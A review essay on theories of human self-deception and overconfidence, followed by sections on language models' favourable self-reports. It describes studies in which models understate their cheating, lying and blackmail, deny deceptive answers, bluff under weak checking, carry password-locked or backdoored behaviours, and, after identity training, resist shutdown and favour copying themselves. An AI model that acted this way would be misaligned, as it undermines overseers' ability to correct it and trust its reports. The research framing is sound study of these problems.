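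McKay and Dennett thought positive illusions, including some about other people, were the best candidates for useful false beliefs. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86% of parents credited their own child with more good qualities than the average child. These beliefs might help couples stay together and keep parents caring for a difficult child. They don't flatter the believer directly, but a supporter of Trivers could reply that sincere admiration helps persuade a partner to stay.

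Other illusions may improve health. In the late 1980s, researchers followed gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Men who realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months sooner than men who did not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms, time since diagnosis and self-reported health. Still, some men may have accepted death because they sensed a decline that these measures missed.

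McKay and Dennett think the benefit of a false belief comes from holding it, not from its being false. A parent who believes her child is exceptional gets the same benefit whether or not the child is. They therefore expect selection to have produced beliefs that people hold regardless of the evidence, some of which happen to be false.

The psychologist Louisa Egan made a similar argument in a 2011 commentary on von Hippel and Trivers. She proposed that self-deception benefits the individual enough to have evolved whether or not it fools anyone else. But McKay and Dennett warn that any benefit to mood would also have to lead to more descendants. In *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, they report that some of their commentators saw no convincing case of a useful false belief, while others thought such cases were obvious.

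The benefits also shrink when someone other than the self-enhancer rates them. Replication Index describes a study of 458 students and both their parents, in which family members rated their own personalities and one another's well-being. People who rated themselves favourably on every trait also reported greater well-being. But these favourable self-ratings were not significantly related to the well-being that all three family members agreed on. The self-enhancers may have inflated their ratings of both their personalities and their well-being, or their illusions may make them happier in ways that their families can't see.

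Measures of physical health show a similar pattern. *Self-enhancement and physical health* (Zell, Stockus and colleagues, 2022) combined 87 studies with 22,415 people and found an average correlation of 0.01 between self-enhancement and health. The correlation was 0.09 when people rated their own health and −0.13 for biological measures such as blood pressure and cortisol, a stress hormone. Most of the studies used questionnaires about socially desirable behaviour, which may measure real virtue as well as exaggeration. In the six studies where people compared themselves with others, the correlation was 0.18. None of the studies involved terminal illness, so they do not test the AIDS result.

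### Which mistake costs more?

Someone deciding whether to compete can make two mistakes. She can fight and lose, or walk away from something she would have won. If the second mistake is worse, she may do better by erring towards confidence. Johnson and Fowler (2009) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*.

Two individuals come across a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, each pays the cost of fighting, *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each knows her own strength, apart from any bias, but misjudges her rival's by an amount *e*, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. She claims the resource only if she thinks she is stronger:

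own strength + *k* > rival's strength ± *e*

Here *k* is her bias. It is positive if she is overconfident, negative if she is underconfident and zero if she sees herself accurately. Her average payoff is:

P(wins a fight) × (*r* − *c*) − P(loses a fight) × *c* + P(is unopposed) × *r*

Johnson and Fowler then worked out which biases could survive competition with the others. If *r*/*c* is above 3/2, the only stable population is one where everyone overrates themselves by exactly *e*. Between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and a population of accurate ones is also stable if *e* is small. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over.

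Suppose the resource is worth 2, *e* is 0.5, and differences in strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that everyone in the population overrates herself by 0.5. The table uses Johnson and Fowler's formulas to show how individuals with different biases would do against these rivals.

| Individual's view of her own strength | Chance of getting the resource | Chance of a fight | Average payoff if a fight costs 1 | Average payoff if a fight costs 4 |
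|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too low | 33% | 9% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Accurate | 40% | 22% | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 too high | 50% | 34% | 0.66 | −0.37 |
| 1 too high | 50% | 48% | 0.52 | −0.93 |

When fights do little damage, moderate overconfidence does best. Suppose an individual is slightly stronger than her rival but overrates him by 0.5. If she saw herself accurately, she would walk away. If she also overrates herself by 0.5, the errors cancel and she claims a resource she can win. Overrating herself by 1 gains her nothing more, because she already gets the resource whenever she is stronger, and it leads her into more fights that she loses. When the damage from a fight is 4, underconfidence does best.

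(The supplement to the paper understates the accurate individual's chance of getting the resource in one formula. The more general formula before it gives the 40% shown here, and the threshold of 3/2 still holds.)

In the model, a rival's estimate of a woman's strength does not depend on how strong she thinks she is, so her confidence would help her even if nobody could detect it or be deceived by it. Against rivals who judge strength accurately, she would also win some resources that a stronger but cautious opponent failed to claim. Johnson and Fowler point out that the model contains no bluffing, and that any benefit from bluffing would be extra.

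The result also holds under more realistic assumptions. If errors about rivals follow a bell curve instead of having a fixed size, overconfidence evolves when *r*/*c* is above about 0.7, and accuracy is stable only if benefits and costs balance exactly. If the winner of a fight bears only a fifth of the loser's cost, the threshold falls to 0.45. Greater uncertainty about rivals favours a larger bias, so Johnson and Fowler expect overconfidence to be worst in unfamiliar situations, such as a war with a new enemy.

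However, the model shows only that bold behaviour can be useful, not that a false belief is. Someone who knew her strength exactly, but claimed any resource unless she seemed more than 0.5 weaker than her rival, would behave like the overconfident individual in every contest. This is Pinker's objection to motivating people with false beliefs. Johnson and Fowler accept that weighing the risks could lead to the same behaviour, but suggest that a biased self-image was simpler to evolve. That may be true, but the model can't show it. The model also doesn't explain why people misremember how generous they were, since forgetting a selfish decision doesn't help anyone win a contest.

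### A side effect of useful habits

Van Leeuwen argues that selection did not favour self-deception at all. He compares it to a spandrel, the tapering triangular surface that results when builders set a dome on rounded arches. An architect who wants the dome and arches gets the spandrels whether or not they are useful. Similarly, he thinks, self-deception results from five useful features of the mind:

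- People avoid discomfort, including the discomfort of bad news.
- They attend to some evidence and ignore the rest, since nobody can attend to everything.
- They do not give up central beliefs every time they meet an awkward fact.
- They prefer simple theories, which take less memory and effort.
- They know, at least implicitly, that some beliefs help to make themselves true. A person may not clear a ditch unless she believes she can.

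In Van Leeuwen's example, Bob's girlfriend is planning to leave him. The signs are obvious, but noticing them hurts, so he pays attention to the few signs that she will stay. A voter whose favourite politician turns out to be corrupt may explain away the news partly because the truth is complicated. He would have to accept that the politician is honest about some things and not others, and that he is a worse judge of character than he thought. The last feature misfires when people think they can win the lottery just by believing they will.

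Some cases of self-deception have no obvious audience. Van Leeuwen imagines a nervous quarterback who will play better if he is calm, so he convinces himself that his coach won't mind if he plays badly. The player has no wish to spread this belief, and may even hope that others think the coach will be furious, so that they pity him.

Self-deception may also fail to convince other people. Van Leeuwen cites a study in which students predicted the future of their romantic relationships less accurately than their roommates and parents, who did not share the students' optimism. But the students probably most needed to convince their partners, and Van Leeuwen does not say what the partners believed.

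He also objects that self-deception would often defeat the purpose of a lie. An early human who wants to keep the food by the river to himself gains nothing by convincing himself that there isn't any. This is a good reason not to expect self-deception about where food is, but it has less force against errors in a person's self-image, because someone who overrates his own fairness can still find food.

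The by-product account is weakest in explaining how people respond to discomfort. Pain usually makes people attend to an injury, so we would expect the discomfort of unwelcome news about oneself to draw attention to the news. Van Leeuwen's account requires it to turn attention away, and a general dislike of discomfort does not explain why selection left people with such a dangerous response. He admits that his five features are probably not a complete explanation. He also leaves open a weaker evolutionary view, that self-deception began as a by-product but survived because it was useful. He guesses, however, that it does more harm than good and persists because selection could not remove it without damaging abilities that people need.

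### Errors without a motive

People may also overrate themselves because they draw reasonable conclusions from limited information. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in 2011 that most people can sensibly believe they are better than average. Suppose half of all drivers are safe, with a 10% chance of having had an accident, and half are risky, with a 50% chance. Out of 100 drivers, 45 safe ones and 25 risky ones will have a clean record. If all each of these 70 drivers knows about her own driving is that she has had no accidents, she should think she has a 64% chance of being in the safer half. All 70 can then place themselves in the safer half without self-deception, even though only 50 drivers belong there.

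People also know more about themselves than about others. Soldà's online participants got most questions right and slightly underestimated their scores, but they overestimated their rank. They may have guessed that other people scored somewhere in the middle, without realising that the test was easy for everyone. The same reasoning should make people rank themselves too low at difficult things. In 1999, the psychologist Justin Kruger found that people put themselves below average at skills such as juggling, which a general wish to feel superior would not explain.

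Ordinary inference can't explain all of these results. In the driving example, the drivers' estimates of their chance of being in the safer half still average exactly 50%, because those who have had accidents expect to be in the less safe half. But the estimates of the Munich contestants who expected no audience averaged more than 50% in both experiments. And a quarter of high school seniors put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others, though if everyone reasoned correctly, at most 2% could think they were more likely than not to be in that group.

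*The Illusion of Moral Superiority* tries to isolate the part of self-enhancement that such reasoning does not justify. Among 270 participants, this unjustified part was largest for morality, the trait they also judged least accurately in other people. The more participants inflated their own morality, the less accurately they tended to judge other people's, with a correlation of −0.73. But the researchers measured accuracy against the average of everyone's self-ratings. If most people exaggerate their own virtue, someone with a realistic view of others would count as inaccurate.

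### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts under four conditions. The last row shows which predictions researchers have tested.

| | Audience: there is someone to persuade | Privacy: there is nobody to persuade | Stakes: being wrong costs the person more | Exposure: listeners will check the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal hypothesis | More bias | No bias, unless it is a fixed habit | Less bias | Less bias |
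| Illusions help their owner | No change | Bias remains | Less bias | No change |
| Uneven costs of error | No change | Bias remains | Less bias, then underconfidence | No change |
| By-product | More bias if the person prepares a case | Bias remains | Less bias if people think harder | No change |
| Ordinary inference | No change | Error remains | No change without new evidence | No change |
| Tested? | Yes: bias increased | Yes: some bias remained | Partly: no clear effect | No |

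No account easily explains all the results. In the persuasion experiments, an audience increased bias, which counts against any account on which other people make no difference. But some bias remained without an audience. In the two Munich experiments, the prospect of persuading employers accounted for about 35% and 59% of the contestants' overconfidence. The interpersonal hypothesis has to treat the rest as a fixed habit, and the by-product account can explain the audience's effect only if the contestants had begun to rehearse their case.

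The evidence about stakes is weaker. Debaters remained about as biased when the reward for accuracy rose tenfold. According to *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses*, earlier research found that people would bet money on their belief that they were above average. These results suggest that people sincerely believe their flattering self-ratings. But losing a bet does much less harm than losing a fight, and the experiments did not test Johnson and Fowler's prediction that people become underconfident when a fight would do them much more harm than the prize is worth.

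Chance and colleagues found that people's overestimates shrank once they saw their real scores, but every account predicts this, because the scores gave them better evidence. A more useful experiment would show the scores only to the listeners. The interpersonal hypothesis, unlike the other accounts, predicts that contestants would privately become more realistic if they knew that employers would check their results before paying them.

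### Is self-deception strategic?

In their 2011 reply to commentators, von Hippel and Trivers grouped the objections into ten questions, including whether the mind has to store the truth, whether self-deception serves people's own goals, and whether ordinary thinking could produce biases that look motivated. They concluded that none of the objections required a major change to their theory. This was partly fair, because a private benefit doesn't rule out a social one, but they had little evidence at the time that the social benefit was more important.

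In 2016 the philosophers Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett argued that treating self-deception as mere biased thinking leaves out the deception. On their view, unconscious processes mislead the person strategically, adapt to changing circumstances and retain some of the truth. They cited psychological research as evidence that the unconscious mind is flexible enough to do this. A critic replied that the research did not establish any such process. If the critic is right, psychologists may have observed only motivated bias.

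Funkhouser and a colleague then looked for everyday examples in self-handicapping, in which people create obstacles for themselves to have an excuse if they fail. In a 1978 experiment by Steven Berglas and Edward Jones, students heard that they had scored 16 out of 20 on a mostly unsolvable test, so they had good reason to doubt they could repeat that score. Before a second test, they could choose between a drug that would supposedly help them and one that would supposedly hold them back. Of the 30 students in this group who chose the supposedly harmful drug, only 2 said they were protecting themselves.

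Funkhouser and his colleague argue that such an excuse protects a person's self-esteem only if she does not realise why she arranged it. Arranging one is a better candidate for strategic self-deception than ignoring bad news, because the student has to anticipate failure and prepare for it. However, many of the others gave a sensible reason. They had scored 16 out of 20, which left more room to get worse than to improve, so the harmful drug would have a clearer effect and help the experiment to work. Some may have been telling the truth, but others may have wanted an excuse to give the experimenter, which would be impression management and need not involve self-deception.

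The strategic view would help the interpersonal hypothesis, because a process that keeps track of the truth could adjust the deception to the audience. But the hypothesis doesn't depend on the strategic view, since a simple tendency to look for favourable evidence before meeting an audience would produce much the same result.

### Can several accounts be true?

The accounts are compatible. People could deceive themselves through selective attention. They could have become confident in general because some errors do more harm than others, and they could become more confident when they expect an audience. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) modelled a population in which overconfidence and bluffing evolve together. Bluffing brought a clear but risky advantage, while overconfidence could harm the overconfident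 individual. Individuals with high real ability could sustain both.

The accounts are rival explanations of the same errors. If a driver overrates herself only because she has had no accidents, her error involves no self-deception for the other accounts to explain. The accounts can also differ on what selection favoured. If overconfidence spread because it helped individuals win contests, its effect on listeners may be a later benefit rather than its selected function.

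Van Leeuwen suspects that self-deception does more harm than good, while McKay and Dennett think some illusions are worth having. They may disagree partly because they use different examples. A bad driver gains little by thinking he is a good one, but parents who overrate their child may look after the child better.

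## Do AI systems describe themselves too favourably?

Companies build language models such as ChatGPT and Claude in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in mostly human writing, which includes people describing themselves. Developers then train it to give answers that people, or other models, prefer. Blandfort and Pawar point out in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) that neither stage rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. When a model says it would never mislead a customer, the statement may describe that model, AI assistants in general, or the assistant its developers would like to have.

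Such claims are easier to check than human ones, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and count what it does.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar gave nine behavioural tests to 12 models, counting three of the most advanced ones twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each subject in a large set of exam questions. The model also estimated these rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. A model could score well if it gave higher estimates for the subjects in which it gave in more often, even if all its estimates were too low.

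A high correlation alone would not show self-knowledge, because a typical assistant could predict its own behaviour from where AI assistants usually give in. The researchers therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between the answers and the model's own behaviour.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
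|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the questions helped predict a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did, and the average of the other models' measured behaviour predicted it better still (0.53).

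Models also showed no advantage in predicting from their own past results. Given a record of its earlier results, a model scored 0.19 at predicting the rest, while a separate model given the same record scored 0.28. When six of the models read one another's records, they did no better with their own (0.24) than with another model's (0.25).

These failures would mean little if all models behaved alike. They nearly did on the test of exam accuracy, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models. On a test of whether customer-service agents break company policy, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models, but self-reports were no better, with a correlation of 0.01. The correlation was still only 0.11 when the models were shown the test material, though they saw just the start of each task and had to forecast a long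 interaction.

More advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

### A favourable shift

Models gave more favourable estimates when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate meant misbehaviour, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher. The estimates therefore shifted towards whichever answer was favourable, as people's times did in the cold-water experiment, and models weren't just giving lower numbers for themselves.

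This looks like the human tendency to think oneself better than average. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared the estimates with the models' actual behaviour, a firmer standard than most studies of human self-enhancement have. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates made from a description were above or below the measured rates. Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.

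| Test | Estimate for itself | Estimate for AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Cheating for a high score | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking company policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets and similar acts | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 | +7 |

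Models understated their own misbehaviour on all six tests, sometimes by a lot. However, the largest difference, on cheating, arose because they overestimated how much other AI agents cheat, while their predictions about themselves were almost right. They underestimated their own exam accuracy, but underestimated that of AI agents in general by more. Once they saw the exact questions in the lying test, they predicted that they would lie 15 points more often than they did. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is exploratory.

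Another result suggests that some denials may not be self-flattery. Six models answered questions about one another by name. On the tool-misuse test, each gave the same flat denial about every model, including those made by competitors. This seems more like caution about accusing a named model than vanity. Models were more willing to admit misconduct when the question didn't name a model.

### Whichever model it is told it is

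*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) looked for favourable bias in simpler choices, using 72 experiments on eight models and about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and had to put one of the names after each word. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o matched the words in GPT's favour 98% of the time against Gemini and 90% against Claude. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the interface meant for programmers, where the figures were 53% and 51% (50% is neutral).

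This is probably because the website gave the model a hidden instruction saying that it was ChatGPT, and the programmers' interface did not. When Lehr and colleagues added one line with the model's name, the preference came back (94% and 91%). When the line falsely identified GPT-4o as Gemini, the model matched the words in GPT's favour only 0.2% of the time. Models also came to prefer "Kingo", which the researchers had invented, when told that they were Kingo. However, when Gemini 2.0 Flash was told it was GPT, it stopped preferring Gemini to GPT but did not come to prefer GPT.

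The assigned name also affected advice. Models rated a security program, a medical chatbot, and a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a candidate who admired GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who admired Gemini at 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12. The option linked to the assigned name scored significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were often under a quarter of a point, but a small bias could decide between similar candidates.

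Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a part, because telling them to be neutral hardly reduced the bias. But a company representative in a novel might promise to be fair and still favour her employer, and a model imitating such characters would do the same. Better evidence is that models with no assigned name still matched good words with "me" and bad ones with "them", though this could also come from human writing. One line of text can reverse the preference, so whatever its source, it does not depend on knowledge of the model's real merits.

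### When a description changes choices

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether changing how models describe themselves also changes their choices. They trained five models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" as one of five things: the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), the process now running, the family of related versions, its goal, or its preferences. They filtered out any dialogue that expressed a wish, a plan or a value judgement. The models then decided whether to approve a maintainer's proposal to end one of these things.

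Each version became more likely to reject losing whatever it had learned to call itself. The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for parameters, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. The versions usually became less resistant to losing the other things. Across this and two related measures, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction.

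The models' trained identities also affected decisions that the dialogues had not mentioned. Models that identified with their parameters approved 74% of proposals to shut them down if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% if an unrelated model would. The four versions whose "I" could exist in several places approved 42% to 53% of proposals to copy them, compared with 15% before training, although the copy had no practical use. When configuring a more capable successor, untrained models made it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time.

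These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, from one training run per version. Hao and Ho did not test whether a model would actually try to copy itself. The results do suggest that a self-description can influence a model's choices without being a record of what the model is like, since the same model could learn any of the five descriptions. Blandfort and Pawar found a related problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at some narrow predictions, but the training also changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

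### Disowning a deceptive answer

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) collected models' answers under instructions to give either a correct answer or a false one, and used another model to flag answers that tried to mislead. They then showed each model two of its own answers to the same question, one flagged and one not, without saying who had written them, and asked which it would be more likely to produce.

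The models mostly rejected their own flagged answers. Qwen3-32B chose them 8.8% of the time on a set of ethical dilemmas and 31% on scenarios with conflicting pressures, but about half the time on a set of disinformation tasks. GPT-OSS-20B chose them between 0% and 8% of the time on every set. When each model saw its flagged answers alone, Qwen called 92% of them deceptive and GPT-OSS 97%, so failure to recognise deception doesn't explain the result.

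The models may have been right to deny that they would give the flagged answers, though they resemble a person who condemns a lie and denies that she would tell it. The flagged answers came from instructions that demanded a falsehood, and the question about which answer they would give contained no such demand. When Qwen answered the dilemmas without those instructions, the monitor flagged none of its answers. Each pair also included an honest answer that the same model had given when nobody asked it to lie.

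Further training apparently changed what Qwen said it would do much more than what it did, which makes the self-predictions look less like self-knowledge. After Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical choices, it picked the flagged answer 48% of the time on the dilemmas and 74% on the scenarios. But it does not seem to have become more deceptive on the scenarios when nobody asked for a falsehood. Among the answers that the researchers later re-scored, the monitor had flagged about 44% of the trained version's and 47% of the original's.

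The models also rated how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. Even when nobody had asked for a falsehood, Qwen and a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rated flagged answers as less likely to be correct. They did the same when they judged those answers in a new conversation, giving flagged answers average ratings of 16% to 56% and the others 77% to 81%. So a model can give an answer that it would rate as doubtful, which is closer to lying than to self-deception.

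However, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model's later answer to a different question does not establish what it believed when it gave the earlier one. Asad and colleagues' own evidence supports this. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished deceptive from honest answers well when the models were judging the answers, but no better than random patterns did when the models were writing them. Perhaps the models recognise a deception only when asked to look for it.

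Some false answers seem to involve no such split. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever a woman's name appeared in the question. Two of these models rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be correct.

### Is there a self-model to deceive?

An AI system can't hold a biased view of itself unless it represents something about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for such representations by changing a model's internal activity. He recorded the pattern produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, sometimes before they had written anything from which they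 could have inferred it. Lindsey stresses that the models still fail most of the time, and that they may invent the other details they give.

Noticing that something is odd requires less self-knowledge than noticing an injected thought. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the question pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported these as injections too, even when told to distinguish them from real injections. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) found that models can detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. They then guess something common and concrete, such as an apple, much as the split-brain patient P.S. made up a reason for choosing a shovel.

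Evidence from other tasks is similarly mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, after special training, predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. But models' judgements about grammar did not match their own word probabilities any better than they matched other models' probabilities. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly reported how random its word choices were set to be, but it relied on clues in the text that any reader could use. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that models can have special access to their own states in some tasks under favourable conditions, but not in general.

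Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might detect a momentary state but know little about its character. The state exists in the network while the model produces its answer. A tendency, such as how often the model gives in to pushback, exists only as a pattern in how it would respond across hundreds of situations, and no single answer contains a record of that pattern. People can't observe their own tendencies directly either, but they remember how they acted and hear complaints from others. Without a similar record of its past behaviour, a model has little evidence about its character to search or interpret in a biased way. Self-deception, in von Hippel and Trivers's broad sense, therefore seems a poor description of most favourable self-reports by current models.

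### Habit, persona or concealment?

Models may have picked up their favourable bias from human writing, which is full of self-flattery. A system that predicts such writing could reproduce the self-flattery without any motive to impress. This would explain why unnamed models link "me" with good words. Gloomy writing about AI might also explain why models predict that other AI agents will cheat far more than they themselves do, but it explains less well why models deny misconduct by named competitors.

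Training towards an approved persona fits the denials better. Developers want an assistant that doesn't misuse tools or cheat, so training may teach a model to describe itself that way whatever it would actually do. If so, models should deny misconduct more firmly when a question makes the misconduct plain. Blandfort and Pawar found this on the cheating test. When the description spelled out that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer to gain points, a Gemini model's average estimate of its own cheating rate fell from 75% to 0%, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. On average, the estimates did not become more accurate, although the description was fuller.

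Training can also suppress true self-reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on models that anyone can download. Before the second stage of training, one model claimed to detect injected thoughts about 40% of the time, whether or not there were any. After that stage, the false claims stopped and the model detected some real injections. The researchers then removed an internal pattern that makes models refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training had apparently given the model the ability to detect injected thoughts and also taught it to deny detecting them.

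The remaining explanation is that the model represents the truth about itself and hides it. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) offer evidence for this in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They prompted a model to focus on its own focus and then asked whether it was conscious. When they weakened internal features associated with deception and role-play, it said yes almost every time, and when they strengthened them, it mostly said no. If the features work as their labels suggest, the model is lying when it gives its usual denial. But nobody can check whether the model is conscious, and weakening the features may just have disabled a disclaimer it learned in training.

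Models' claims about their own behaviour can be checked, and the evidence that they conceal what they know about it is weak. If models knew how often they did something and hid it, indirect questions should reveal it. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey method for embarrassing topics, in which the respondent says only how many statements on a list are true and so never admits to any one of them. This revealed nothing where direct questions had failed. Promising anonymity did not stop the denials either. Using slang and reassuring the model that models do this all the time worked for one model on one test. Asking which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.22, so models may be holding something back. It could easily be general knowledge about AI assistants, since asking about AI agents in general also helped. Blandfort and Pawar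 accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

It is also hard to say what truth a model would be hiding. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily respond to the description of a situation by playing a role.

The persona explanation currently best fits the denials of misconduct, while a habit copied from people may account for much of the preference for "me". Researchers could get better evidence by measuring when the favourable shift appears, since some developers publish versions of a model from each stage of training. If the shift is present after pretraining, the model probably copied it from people. If it appears only when training rewards preferred answers, the persona is the more likely source. Researchers could also reward a model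 for admitting faults and see whether the shift reverses.

Testing for concealment requires a model whose faults researchers already know. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes models trained to have particular behaviours, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers trained a small add-on to make such models report their behaviour, and tested it on models not used in its training. If the add-on can report a bad behaviour that the unaided model denies, the information is somewhere in the network. The unaided model might still have been unable to use that information, just as a brain scan can reveal things the person doesn't know. To show concealment, researchers would have to alter the stored information and find that the denial changes as a result.

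## Does selecting AI for approval or winning make its self-reports less honest?

Developers train language models to give answers that people approve of, and some researchers now let AI agents compete for customers. Trivers argued that similar pressures gave people a flattering view of themselves. His argument only partly applies to AI, and the differences between AI and people change what it predicts.

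### From natural selection to training

To train a model on human feedback, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The table matches this process with the parts of Trivers's theory.

| | Human evolution | AI development |
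|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who persuade others leave more offspring | Training strengthens answers that score well, and companies keep versions that retain users or win contests |
| Audience | Mates, allies and rivals | Raters, reward models, users and clients |
| Detection | Listeners notice signs of lying or check the facts | Automatic tests, audits and users who later find out |
| Cost of a false self-model | Lost fights, wasted effort and hunger | Failed tasks, if anything in training penalises them |

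The analogy between human evolution and AI training is least reliable when it comes to the consequences of a false self-model. A hunter who overrates his aim goes hungry even if nobody notices his mistake. But a chatbot that overstates how carefully it checks its work is penalized in training only if a rater notices or its score depends on the checking.

### Where the comparison fails

A language model has no facial expressions that could reveal a lie. If a typed lie looks the same as a sincere mistake, believing the lie doesn't make it harder to detect, so by the cost-benefit condition given earlier, belief brings no advantage. Typed lies may still be detectable, since human liars give themselves away mostly through their words. Even so, we should expect selection for approval to produce false statements more readily than false beliefs.

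Natural selection spreads useful random mutations over generations, but training changes a single network directly, in whatever direction raises its score. A habit of flattery could therefore appear within one training run. Models also do not reproduce, so they have no offspring to benefit from the flattery, and training favours a model's "interests" only where they happen to match the score.

The most hopeful difference between AI training and human evolution is that developers can reward accurate self-reports directly. Evolution could select for self-knowledge only through the consequences of people's actions. A developer can measure how often a model gives in to pressure and reward it for reporting that rate correctly.

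### When flattery should spread

Suppose an AI system reports on its own work. A favourable report earns approval *F*, and an honest admission of a fault earns *H*. Someone checks the report with probability *c*, and a false one that fails the check costs *P*. A false favourable report then earns (1 − *c*)*F* − *cP* on average, so training should favour it over the admission when

*c* < (*F* − *H*) / (*F* + *P*)

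If *F* is 10, *H* is 6 and *P* is 5, a false report brings a higher average reward than an honest one as long as people check fewer than about 27% of reports. If developers raise *H*, the reward for an admission, to 10, any checking makes honesty the better policy. Self-reports should therefore become more flattering where people reward favourable ones and seldom check them. The self-model behind the reports might become more flattering too, but only if the model uses its own descriptions to make choices, as Hao and Ho's models did, and nothing penalises the bad choices that follow.

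In the closest test, reported in *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on questions where one answer earned a reward without any check. For example, a model asked whether a program was faulty could say "correct" and always earn *b*, or say "buggy" and give an input meant to make the program fail, which earned *r* if a checker confirmed the failure. When the program is faulty, "correct" is a bluff. If the model's attempts to prove the fault succeed with probability *p*, honesty earns more than bluffing on average when *pr* is greater than *b*. For a model that succeeds 77% of the time, *r* must be more than about 1.3 times *b* for honesty to earn more.

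They tested this in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. In training runs well below the threshold, the model usually ended up giving the honest kind of answer 20% of the time or less. No run above the threshold ended that way. Checking also had an effect beyond raising the average reward. In each of nine pairs of runs below the threshold, one model earned *r* only for valid proofs, while the other earned it at random, at the first model's initial success rate. All nine models with random rewards ended up bluffing, but five of the nine with a checker ended up mostly honest, because they got better at proving their answers.

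Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also did harm. When *pr* was three times *b*, the share of correct programs that two code models called correct fell from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52% after. A developer who rewards admissions of fault too heavily might similarly get false confessions.

The bluffing models do not seem to have lost track of the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity before training. The classifier could still tell true statements from false ones in all ten models that had learned to bluff on that task. Given one of each, it scored the true statement higher 92% to 99% of the time. This fits the prediction that a speaker without a face has no need to believe its own lies, although the models were bluffing about puzzles rather than themselves. The internal scores for false statements had also moved towards "true",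 far enough that the classifier's original cutoff misjudged 55% to 98% of them.

### What people reward

Researchers have studied sycophancy much more, meaning the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them even when the users are wrong. Sycophancy differs from self-flattery, but the same ratings shape both.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. If *q* is the share of its answers that already agree, then for a small amount of training:

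Change in agreement ≈ *β* × *q*(1 − *q*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

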